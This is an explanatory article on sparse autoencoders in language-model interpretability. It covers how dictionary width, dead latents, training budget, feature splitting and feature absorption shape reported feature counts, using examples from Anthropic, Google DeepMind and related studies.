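# How dictionary size and training budget limit feature counts from sparse autoencoders

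## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its feature count counts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity, which is hard to read directly, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many directions on the list respond to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Researchers therefore often use SAEs in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

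Reports on SAEs usually give a large feature count. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million learned features in total, and added that many of these probably overlap. The first figure is the number of slots that the researchers gave the largest autoencoder before training, and the second is the total across all the Gemma autoencoders. These totals differ from the number of concepts found in the model because some slots stay empty and others hold nearly the same thing.

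### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A single number in the list often has no single clear meaning, because it may be high for several unrelated properties of the text.

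According to the linear representation hypothesis, each property that a model represents, called a feature, has its own direction in the model's activation space. An activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. One feature might be "the text is in French" and another "the text mentions a dog". At a token in a French sentence about a dog, the activation would contain both directions.

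A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, so a model that kept its features perfectly separate could hold at most *n* of them in a layer. The superposition hypothesis is that models hold more than *n*, because their feature directions overlap a little and most features are absent at most tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along each of the other two gives −½. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel out, and no method can distinguish this state from one with no features. The arrangement therefore works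 only if the features seldom occur together.

If superposition holds, a layer may represent many times more features than it has dimensions, and researchers can't determine the number from the model's architecture. They can inspect the feature directions in toy models, but in a trained language model they have to estimate both the directions and their number. The SAE is a tool for estimating the directions, not their number.

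### How the autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first is the encoder. It takes an activation **x** with *n* numbers and computes *M* new numbers, most of them zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ are learned weights, and σ is a function that switches weak entries off. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from what remains:

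$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each of the *M* units is a latent. A latent's encoder weights decide when it fires, that is, when $z_i$ is above zero, and its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is what it then adds to the reconstruction. All the decoder directions together form the dictionary, and *M* is the dictionary's width. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

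$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{z})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and the researchers choose its weight λ. Some pressure of this sort is necessary because *M* is usually much larger than *n*. Without it, the network could copy every activation exactly by keeping many latents on all the time, and the individual directions would not have to mean anything. The main versions of the SAE enforce sparsity in different ways:

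- The L1 version uses a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and sets *S* to the sum of the latents' activations, so every bit of activity has a cost.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest values at each token, turns the rest into zero and needs no penalty term.
- BatchTopK makes the same selection over a whole batch of tokens, so that *k* holds only on average and one token can use more latents than another.
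- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, turns everything below it into zero, and sets *S* to the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty has the side effect of pulling all activations towards zero, including those that the reconstruction needs at full size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason the team at OpenAI chose TopK.

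Many sources, including Templeton and colleagues, call the SAE's units "features". Lieberum and colleagues call them "latents" to distinguish the learned directions from the conceptual features they are supposed to capture. From here on, "latent" means a unit of the autoencoder and "feature" means a property that the studied model itself represents. The 34 million "features" of Claude 3 Sonnet are therefore latents, and whether a particular latent matches a feature is an empirical question.

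### The width is a choice

Researchers choose *M*, the number of latents, before training, and training does not change it. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, although the layer did not have three different numbers of features. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the width *M* as separate from the unknown number of features, and they read published widths as descriptions of fitted dictionaries.

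Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, consider what happens when an autoencoder's width, its number of latents, doesn't match the number of concepts. If there are fewer latents than concepts, some concepts have no latent or some latents mix several concepts. If there are more, the surplus latents never fire usefully or share a concept with other latents. This framework is helpful, but researchers can't use it to tell which case they are in, because the right number is unknown and depends on how finely they divide concepts. For example, they could count "dog" as one concept or as two hundred breeds.

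Reconstruction quality is not a general way to choose the right width for an SAE, because extra latents can improve the reconstruction whether or not they match anything the model represents. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary has a direction for every possible activation and uses just one latent per token. This dictionary would reconstruct activations perfectly and with maximal sparsity, but it would have no interesting structure.

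### Terms that describe a training run

**L0** is the average number of latents active on a token. In a TopK SAE, researchers set it directly as *k*. In L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, they control it indirectly through λ. The average latent fires on a share L0/*M* of tokens, where *M* is the dictionary width. With an L0 of 50, that is one token in 328 for 16,384 latents and one in about 21,000 for 1,048,576 latents. So at a fixed L0, latents in a wider dictionary must fire less often on average.

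**Explained variance** is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always predicting the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. An EV of 0 means that the SAE does no better than this, and an EV of 1 means that it reconstructs the activations perfectly. EV should be reported with L0, because more active latents make reconstruction easier. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs of equal width, about 32,000 latents, on one layer of the language model Llama-3.1 8B. A BatchTopK SAE with 32 active latents per token reached an EV of 0.680. A JumpReLU SAE reached 0.763, but it used about 100 active latents per token. They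 rightly do not conclude from this that JumpReLU is better.

A **dead latent** is one that does not fire on a large test sample, and the others are alive. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues followed them. Whether a latent counts as dead therefore depends on the sample. If a latent responds to something that occurs independently at each token with a probability of one in 100 million, it will look dead in about nine out of ten samples of this size, even if it works perfectly.

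The **training budget** is the number of token activations the SAE is trained on, counting repeats. Lieberum and colleagues trained their narrowest SAEs, with about 16,400 latents, on 4 billion tokens each, and their widest, with about a million latents, on 16 billion each. The width grew 64-fold but the budget only fourfold, so the widest SAEs had one sixteenth as many training tokens per latent as the narrowest.

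**Unique activations** are the distinct activations in the training data. Koriagin and colleagues count these separately from the training budget because researchers can store a limited set of activations and go through it many times. If a feature occurs at a token with probability *p*, and tokens are independent, a set of *U* unique activations has a $(1-p)^U$ chance of containing no example of it. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens and a set of 10 million activations, this chance is about 37%. Further passes over the same set do not add an example. Neighbouring tokens in a text are related, so the formula is only a rough guide.

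The **seed** is the random starting point of a run. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, started with random decoder directions, which training then adjusted. A different seed gives different starting directions, so runs with different seeds may not learn the same dictionary.

### Four counts from one run

Someone could report at least four different numbers as the feature count of a single trained SAE. The width and the number of alive latents are easy to obtain. The number of latents that pass an interpretability test and the number without a near-duplicate depend on more decisions.

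Interpretability tests are now mostly automatic. One language model reads texts on which a latent fires strongly and writes an explanation, and a second model uses the explanation to predict the latent's behaviour on other texts. Researchers usually test a sample of latents and extrapolate. The results depend heavily on how the explanations are scored. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Test texts drawn at random from a large collection will probably mention neither. An explanation that covers only Socrates then gets a perfect score, because the second model correctly predicts "does not fire" every time. Zhang and Wang's test avoids this by asking the second model to rank three texts on which the latent's activation is low, medium and high.

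Even a well-designed test shows only that a latent has a pattern people can describe. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that training found a feature the model uses.

Researchers usually identify near-duplicates by the cosine similarity between two decoder directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They find each latent's nearest neighbour and flag the latent if the similarity reaches a cut-off. Zhang and Wang use 0.7 as their main cut-off, while *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) uses 0.9. In any given dictionary, the lower cut-off will flag at least as many latents.

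What counts as a near-duplicate is also debatable. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents for the small language model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same next word more likely in most of 18 test prompts. Yet the two latents fired 316 and 57 times and fired together only 7 times. They are nearly duplicates in direction but clearly distinct in when they fire. The redundancy check in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), a study of SAEs for image models, relies on how often latents fire together, so it would count this pair as distinct.

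An example with invented numbers shows how far the four counts can differ. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 latents, and 38,000 of them never fire on 10 million test tokens. Researchers test 500 of the alive latents and 350 pass, which suggests that about 70% of all alive latents would pass. Separately, 18,000 alive latents have a neighbour above the cosine cut-off.

| Count | Invented value | What could change it without any retraining |
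|---|---|---|
| Width | 100,000 | Nothing |
| Alive latents | 62,000 | The size and type of the text sample |
| Latents that pass an interpretability test | about 43,400 | The models that explain and predict, the scoring, the pass mark |
| Alive latents without a near-duplicate | 44,000 | The similarity measure and its cut-off |

The last two values are close, but they may not describe the same latents. From these figures alone, the number of latents that meet both conditions could be anywhere from 25,400 to 43,400. The count also depends on how one treats the 18,000 latents with near-duplicates. If they fall into 6,000 groups of three, keeping one latent from each group would give 50,000 distinct directions. The number of features in the model could be smaller than all of these counts or far larger than the width.

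### How the count depends on the run

The table covers choices that researchers make after training, but a new training run can also change the counts. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one broad latent with several more specific ones, which raises the number of alive latents even though the dictionary covers no new subject. Dead latents, which do nothing, make the number of alive latents smaller than the dictionary width, by an amount that varies with the width and the training method.

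The third is undertraining, which means that the dictionary's loss or latents would still change appreciably with more training. Rare features are most at risk because they appear in few training examples, and some may be missing from the dictionary only because training stopped too early. A researcher who finds no latent for such a feature therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks it.

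## A one-layer model decomposed at 512 to 131,072 latents

The term feature splitting comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early Anthropic study that trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. The SAEs were trained on the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each token separately. This MLP has 512 neurons, so each activation is a list of 512 numbers. The SAEs ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. All used an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length one.

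The researchers collected 10 billion activations and trained on just over 8 billion of them, using each one once. That comes to about 16 million activations per latent in the narrowest dictionary and 62,500 in the widest, so the dictionaries differ in training per latent as well as in width.

Most of the detailed analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never fired on 100 million test tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of the very rare latents and suspected that they were an artefact of training. They left out both groups, so the number of latents worth studying was 460 lower than the dictionary's width. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, compared with 94.5% for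 the widest dictionary.

### How the latents split

Base64 encodes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of these strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Two of the three were easy to describe, since one fired more on letters and the other more on digits. They predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Two neighbouring digits would normally form one token, so after a token with a single digit, the next token is unlikely to start with another. The third latent puzzled them until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. It fired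 on base64 strings that encode ordinary readable text. They had not been looking for this distinction, and it did not appear in the narrowest dictionary.

The latent for "the" in mathematical prose also split. At 512 latents, a single latent fired on it and raised the probability of general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem". At 16,384 latents, there were more specific versions, which included one for machine learning that raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology that did so for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory that did so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". One even larger dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

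Bricken and colleagues found that latents both split and merge from one dictionary width to the next. They linked latents in different dictionaries whose activations were similar on the tokens where at least one of the two fired. Because latents merge as well as split, those in a wider dictionary can't always be grouped under single parents in a narrower one to get a stable count. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent for "the" in technical writing and another for machine-learning text. In a wider dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text descends from both, so it has no single parent.

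### The conjecture of an idealised feature set

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had unlimited size. Many of these features would form tight clusters of similar directions. A narrow dictionary would cover a whole cluster with one latent, while a wider one would divide it among several. Dictionaries of different widths would therefore describe the same features at different levels of detail.

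*Towards Monosemanticity* infers that, if this is right, the "correct number of features" matters less than it seems. A dictionary that is too narrow still gives a usable summary, and a researcher can consult a wider one where the detail matters. The paper's base64 analysis started with one broad latent, then used three narrower ones from a wider dictionary to explain that latent's behaviour.

Several of their results fit the conjecture. The decoder directions form clusters, with the base64 latents from different dictionary sizes close together. The finer latents also differ in what they make the model predict, although the SAE was trained only on activations, not on the model's output. When the researchers trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, they got many latents for single tokens but could make little sense of the others, so the richer latents depend on what the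 model had learned and not just on patterns in the text. Latents from the 4,096-latent dictionary had a median activation correlation of 0.72 with their best match in a second model trained from another random start, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons.

These results don't show that the series was approaching a final list of features. Each increase in width produced more and rarer latents, which Bricken and colleagues took as a sign that they had not found all the model's features. But splitting alone would also produce rarer latents, since each part of a split latent fires on fewer tokens than the whole did, so the trend is consistent with both explanations.

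The researchers thought some features might be continuous families with more than one dimension, which no finite list of directions describes uniquely, in which case the correct number of features "may not be well-posed". They also suspected that the L1 penalty might favour a separate latent for each combination, such as "the" in physics, even where the model represents "the" and physics independently.

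### Why sparsity rewards splitting

A small example shows how strong this second effect can be. Let **p**, **a** and **b** be unit vectors at right angles to each other, standing for, say, "dog", "labrador" and "poodle". For now, **p** always occurs with exactly one of the other two, each at strength 1, so the activation is either **p** + **a** or **p** + **b**.

A dictionary with three latents, one per direction, reconstructs both activations perfectly. It needs two active latents each time, and their activations add up to an L1 cost of 2. Now take a dictionary with only two latents, which point along **p** + **a** and **p** + **b**. The arrow **p** + **a** has length √2, and decoder directions have length one, so the latent has to fire at strength √2:

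$$\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{a} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{a}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The reconstruction is again perfect, but with one active latent and an L1 penalty of about 1.41. This is the lowest possible penalty for an exact reconstruction, because directions of length one with a total activation below √2 cannot add up to a vector of length √2. The general "dog" latent is gone, and bringing it back would not lower the loss. Training a TopK SAE also favors the combined latent, which takes up one of the *k* places instead of two and leaves the other free to reconstruct something else.

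With one latent for all these tokens, the best direction is the average of the two activations if labradors and poodles are equally common. This "dog" latent mixes the two breeds and misses a quarter of the squared length of every activation. Adding a second latent removes the error and replaces the broad latent with two narrow ones, as in the base64 case. Shi and colleagues discuss the effect of having too few latents under the name hedging, where a dictionary merges correlated features into one to reduce its error.

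The example also weakens one piece of evidence for the conjecture. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the predictions is roughly linear, so a latent along **p** + **a** will promote the words that **p** promotes and the words that **a** promotes, even if the model has no joint feature for the pair. The model could therefore have either one feature or two when "the" in machine-learning text leads to "dataset". Bricken and colleagues believe that joint features exist to some extent, because a model that could only add the effects of "the" and physics would make less precise predictions than one with a feature for the combination. This is a reasonable argument about what would help the model, but they did not test it separately for these latents.

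The incentive can also exist without a hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent, which can match the reconstruction of separate "red" and "triangle" latents with fewer active units. Red things and triangles also occur separately, so the dictionary needs more latents for those cases, and a wide dictionary has enough latents to include them.

### When the general feature also occurs alone

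Now suppose some texts mention a dog without naming a breed, so **p** sometimes occurs alone. The two combined latents cannot reconstruct this activation exactly, because each would add some **a** or **b**, so the dictionary needs a third latent along **p**. Three latents allow two natural solutions, which the table compares for 100 invented dog tokens.

| Tokens | Cost with latents p, a, b | Cost with latents p, p + a, p + b |
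|---|---|---|
| 60 with **p** alone | 60 | 60 |
| 20 with **p** and **a** | 40 | about 28 |
| 20 with **p** and **b** | 40 | about 28 |
| All 100 | 140 | about 117 |

Both solutions have the same width and reconstruct everything perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. In it, the "dog" latent fires on only 60 of the 100 dog tokens. It doesn't fire on labradors and poodles because their own latents already supply the dog direction. This pattern is called feature absorption, and an ordinary SAE encoder can produce it exactly. If the "dog" latent's encoder weights are **p** − **a** − **b**, its value is 1 when **p** is alone and 0 when either breed is present.

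The gap is hard to detect by inspecting the latent, because its decoder direction is exactly **p** and it fires only on texts about dogs. Finding the 40 texts it misses requires starting from a list of dog texts and checking whether the latent fires on each.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who named the effect in *A is for Absorption*, prove a version of this result. They introduce a number δ, which runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. If the general feature occurs with the specific one with probability $p_{11}$ and alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average sparsity cost is

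$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

while the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. More absorption is always cheaper. Their decoder directions may grow longer than one, so a fully absorbed token costs 1 in their proof instead of 1.41. Fixing the length at one changes the cost of a token with both features to $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. As Shi and colleagues point out, the proof compares solutions within one family, with features at right angles and constant strengths, and does not show that the best dictionary overall must absorb.

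To test whether training finds such solutions, Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four known features and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature occur only with another, changing nothing else, and the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present. The SAE therefore failed to recover all four features, even though it had enough latents to do so.

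Absorption can also occur without perfect nesting. In a variant where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, on a slightly larger set of 12 features.

### First letters in Gemma 2

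Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues needed a property with known answers that the model demonstrably uses. They chose the first letter of a word. They gave the small model Gemma-2-2B prompts with worked examples ("tartan has the first letter: T"), followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply.

They then trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activation at the word, and used it as the reference for what the activation contains. They ran the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the same activations and, for each letter, picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

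No SAE's letter latents classified words as well as the probes did. With few active latents per token, the letter latents were seldom wrong when they fired but missed many words. They caught more words when many latents were active, but also made more false alarms.

One SAE from layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a clear "starts with S" latent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of firings that were correct with the share of words caught, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", a word that the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" direction.

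Two interventions showed that this small component mattered. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model's preference for the letter S dropped far more than when they switched off any other latent. After they removed only the part of the latent that lies along the probe direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was getting its first-letter information through the "short" latent, although a person reading that latent's top examples would label it only as the word "short".

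Chanin and colleagues also found ordinary splitting in a layer 0 SAE, where one latent fired on words with a lowercase "l" and another on words with a capital "L". This does little harm to an inventory, because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter. To detect splits automatically, the researchers trained classifiers on one latent, then two, then three, and counted an added latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

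Their measure of absorption starts from those splits and has three steps:

1. Find the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fire.
2. Switch off each active latent in turn, using a faster approximation, and see how much the model's preference for the correct letter falls.
3. Count a word as absorbed if one latent has by far the largest effect and its direction has at least a slight similarity to the probe's.

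The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number of words the probe gets right. It rose with width and with sparsity. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates in the sweep at about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own L1 and TopK SAEs for other small models, so absorption is not specific to the Gemma dictionaries.

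The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then Gemma has moved the letter information to another position in the text. First letters are unusually prone to absorption, since any word in the vocabulary could have its own more specific latent, so the rate for other kinds of features could be quite different.

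People may use a wider dictionary to get a more complete inventory, but absorption can make individual latents less complete. A latent for "starts with S" can appear at both widths, and so count as the same entry, while covering fewer S words in the wider dictionary. Chanin and colleagues saw a practical effect of this kind when they tried to change the letter Gemma would give by switching one letter latent off and another on. The edits worked better with the 16,000-latent SAEs than with the 65,000-latent ones. Later designs such as Matryoshka autoencoders, which train smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, are meant to preserve the general latents.

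### When an optimal dictionary must split or absorb

The examples so far compare particular solutions. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks what must be true of any dictionary that training could not improve by a small change. His analysis drops the encoder and lets each latent take whatever non-negative activation minimises the loss, which includes an L1 penalty. The dictionary directions have length one.

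The main result is a convex-hull condition. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. To check a latent, one collects all the tokens on which it is inactive and records how active the other latents are there, relative to their average activity. The similarities between the latent's direction and all the others, with their signs reversed, must lie within the convex hull of these records. This means that while one latent is inactive, the others must still cover enough of their usual range. They need more range the more their directions differ from the inactive latent's.

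For a pair of latents *d* and *e* that are sometimes silent together, the condition reduces to

$$1 - \cos\theta_{de} \;\le\; \frac{\text{highest activation of } e \text{ while } d \text{ is silent}}{\text{average activation of } e}$$

where $\theta_{de}$ is the angle between their directions. Take *d* as "dog" and *e* as "labrador". If every labrador token is also a dog token and both latents fire correctly, "labrador" never fires while "dog" is silent. The right side is then zero, and the condition holds only if the two directions are identical. A dictionary with a complete "dog" latent and a separate "labrador" latent is therefore never optimal under this loss.

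The reason is the same trade-off as in the worked example. If the directions start at right angles, training can tilt the "labrador" direction towards "dog" by a small amount ε and let the "dog" latent fire ε less on labradors. This removes ε from the L1 penalty, while lengthening the labrador component adds only about ε²/2, so the first small step towards absorption always lowers the penalty.

Dorrell shows that splitting and absorption both remove the conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive. After splitting, only breed latents remain. After absorption, the "dog" latent covers only dogs of no listed breed. He therefore regards absorption as a form of splitting with a leftover class.

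He tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on GPT-2 small. Among the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, he found no violations in 14 million ordered pairs on text that resembled the training data. On French text, German text and code, some pairs violated the condition, usually because one latent fired only where another was active. This agrees with the theory, but the test is easy to pass because latents that seldom fire have a low average, so a single token with the specific latent on and the general one off can be enough. Still, the result suggests that the absence of nested latents in a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks nested features, because the training objective would remove nested latents anyway.

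A second theory from 2026 concerns families in which several specific features are active at once. *HiPACE* (2026) compares a compact code for the family with a code that represents its members separately, and derives a critical sparsity weight

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

for *k* active members that each differ from the shared direction by an amount α. The formula matches a simple trade: the compact code saves *k* − 1 penalties and leaves an error of α² for each member. Above this weight, the dictionary does better with the shared direction and loses the members. *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although here the general direction displaces the specific ones, the reverse of what happened with "short". In both theories, what ends up in the dictionary depends on how the experimenter sets the loss as well as on what the model represents.

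Dorrell also works out what happens as the dictionary grows without limit, which bears on the 2023 conjecture. If two latents with different directions fire on the same activation, replacing them with a single latent that points along that activation lowers the loss. With unlimited latents, one optimal dictionary therefore has a latent for every activation in the training data. Gao and colleagues described the same uninteresting limit for sparsity in general.

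The optimal dictionary can be smaller when activations lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias, since one latent can represent them all at different strengths. Activations very close to the bias need no latent. The dog example has only three directions, **p**, **p** + **a** and **p** + **b**, so three latents are enough however much data there is. But if the strength of "labrador" can vary independently of "dog", every ratio between the two is a separate direction, and each new ratio in the data can justify another latent.

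So for this loss, an unlimited dictionary does not generally return an idealised set of features. This result is for an idealised problem, and a real encoder trained on finite data may stop far short of that limit. The conjecture could also hold in a weaker form, in which some intermediate width matches the model's features best. But then the choice of width matters much more, and researchers can't determine when to stop widening the dictionary from either the loss or the steady appearance of new latents.

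## Claude 3 Sonnet at 1, 4 and 34 million latents

In May 2024, eight months after the one-layer study, Templeton and colleagues applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) cite the study's largest dictionary, which has 34 million latents, as an example of the practical limits on how complete an SAE can be.

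All three dictionaries describe the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, halfway through the model. The SAEs used the same L1 penalty weight, kept fewer than 300 latents active on an average token and reproduced at least 65% of the variance. The SAEs' training text resembled part of the text on which Anthropic had trained Sonnet, but it included no images and none of the dialogues used to train Sonnet as an assistant. The counts below therefore apply to one layer and one kind of text.

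### Alive latents at each width

Templeton and colleagues give the exact widths and the approximate share of dead latents. The number of alive latents follows from these.

| Width | Dead share | Alive latents | Width relative to the narrowest | Alive latents relative to the narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.03 million | 1 | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | 4 | 2.7 |
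| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million | 32 | 11.4 |

A dictionary 32 times as wide therefore had only about 11 times as many alive latents. The second increase in width also added fewer alive latents per slot than the first. Going from 1 to 4 million added 3.1 million slots and 1.7 million alive latents, or 54 for every 100 slots. Going from 4 to 34 million added 29.4 million slots and 9 million alive latents, or 31 for every 100. In the widest dictionary, nearly 22 million slots were empty, almost twice as many as were in use.

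The shares of dead latents depend partly on how the researchers trained the SAEs, so they don't show that the layer has little more than 12 million features to find. Templeton and colleagues expected that a better training procedure would leave fewer latents dead. Gao and colleagues developed one that left very few, and used it to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

The number of alive latents also doesn't show how many of them are meaningful. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons from the model and found the latents clearly more interpretable on average. This is a good argument for using SAEs instead of neurons, but the comparison doesn't measure what share of the 11.7 million alive latents would pass a given test. The team also didn't estimate how many are near-duplicates. So of the four counts one could report for an SAE, only the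 width and the number of alive latents are available for these dictionaries.

### The training budget

The researchers used a scaling-law analysis to choose the number of training steps for the widest dictionary. They trained many smaller SAEs with different widths and numbers of steps, looked for the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute, and extrapolated the trend. They used each activation only once, so more steps meant more data.

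This procedure answers the question of how to spend a fixed amount of computing. It does not find the point at which training stops helping. With *M* latents and *T* steps, the cost of a run is proportional to *M* × *T*. At the cheapest combination for a given loss *L*, a small percentage increase in either one must lower the loss equally:

$$M\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial M} = T\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}$$

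In a compute-optimal SAE, a little extra compute would lower the loss by the same amount whether it went to a wider dictionary or to longer training. Otherwise, the researchers could get a lower loss with the same total compute by moving some from one to the other. So as long as a wider dictionary would still lower the loss, longer training at the same width would too. Training therefore stops short of convergence by design, though we can't tell from this condition how far short.

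Templeton and colleagues also found that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with the computing budget than the best number of training steps, so following this rule at larger budgets gives each latent less training data. They did not publish token counts for the three runs, and they describe choosing the number of steps this way only for the widest one. Readers therefore cannot work out how much of the rise in dead latents, from 2% to 65%, came from the greater width and how much from the amount of training per latent.

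A dictionary can also come close to the lowest loss for its compute budget and still miss many rare features, because the loss is an average over all tokens and a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has little direct effect on it. The researchers call the loss a proxy, which they used because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones.

### San Francisco and earthquakes

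Some of the additional alive latents in the larger dictionaries divided subjects that the smallest one already covered. Templeton and colleagues examined the latents nearest to one for the Golden Gate Bridge in all three dictionaries, measuring closeness by the cosine similarity between decoder directions. The dictionary with 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven, each for something more specific.

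In the same neighborhood, the dictionaries with 4 and 34 million latents had a group of latents for earthquakes. The 1 million latent dictionary had no counterpart there, and none of its closest latents seemed related to earthquakes. The larger dictionaries therefore seem to cover a concept that the smallest one missed, which feature splitting alone would not produce.

The two examples show that latents split and that new subjects appear, but not how often each happens. Between the narrowest and the widest dictionary, the number of alive latents grew by a factor of 11.4, and the San Francisco latent split into eleven. If every latent had split that way, splitting would account for nearly all the growth, and the widest dictionary would cover hardly any new subjects. The earthquake latents rule out splitting as the only source of growth, but one neighbourhood among millions of directions is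 too small a sample to estimate the proportions.

The earthquake case shows only that the narrowest dictionary had no latent near the earthquake direction. That dictionary could still have reconstructed activations about earthquakes from several broader latents, such as those for natural disasters and geology. In that case, the wider dictionaries would have given earthquakes their own latent, but the narrowest one would already have captured the information.

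### The borough test

To see how much of a subject the dictionaries covered, the researchers needed lists of concepts that did not come from the dictionaries themselves. They used families such as the boroughs of London and the chemical elements, and tested each member in three steps:

1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
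2. They took the five latents with the highest activations. Sonnet then received texts on which each of these fired and wrote an explanation of what the latent responds to.
3. A person read the five explanations and decided whether any of them named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing.

The last step could require a fine judgement. An explanation such as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count, while one containing "especially Richard Feynman" barely qualified.

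Coverage rose with dictionary width, but even in the widest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs. Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them, so a lack of knowledge in the model doesn't explain the missing latents. The researchers concluded that the model has many more features than they had found, and that larger SAEs might extract them.

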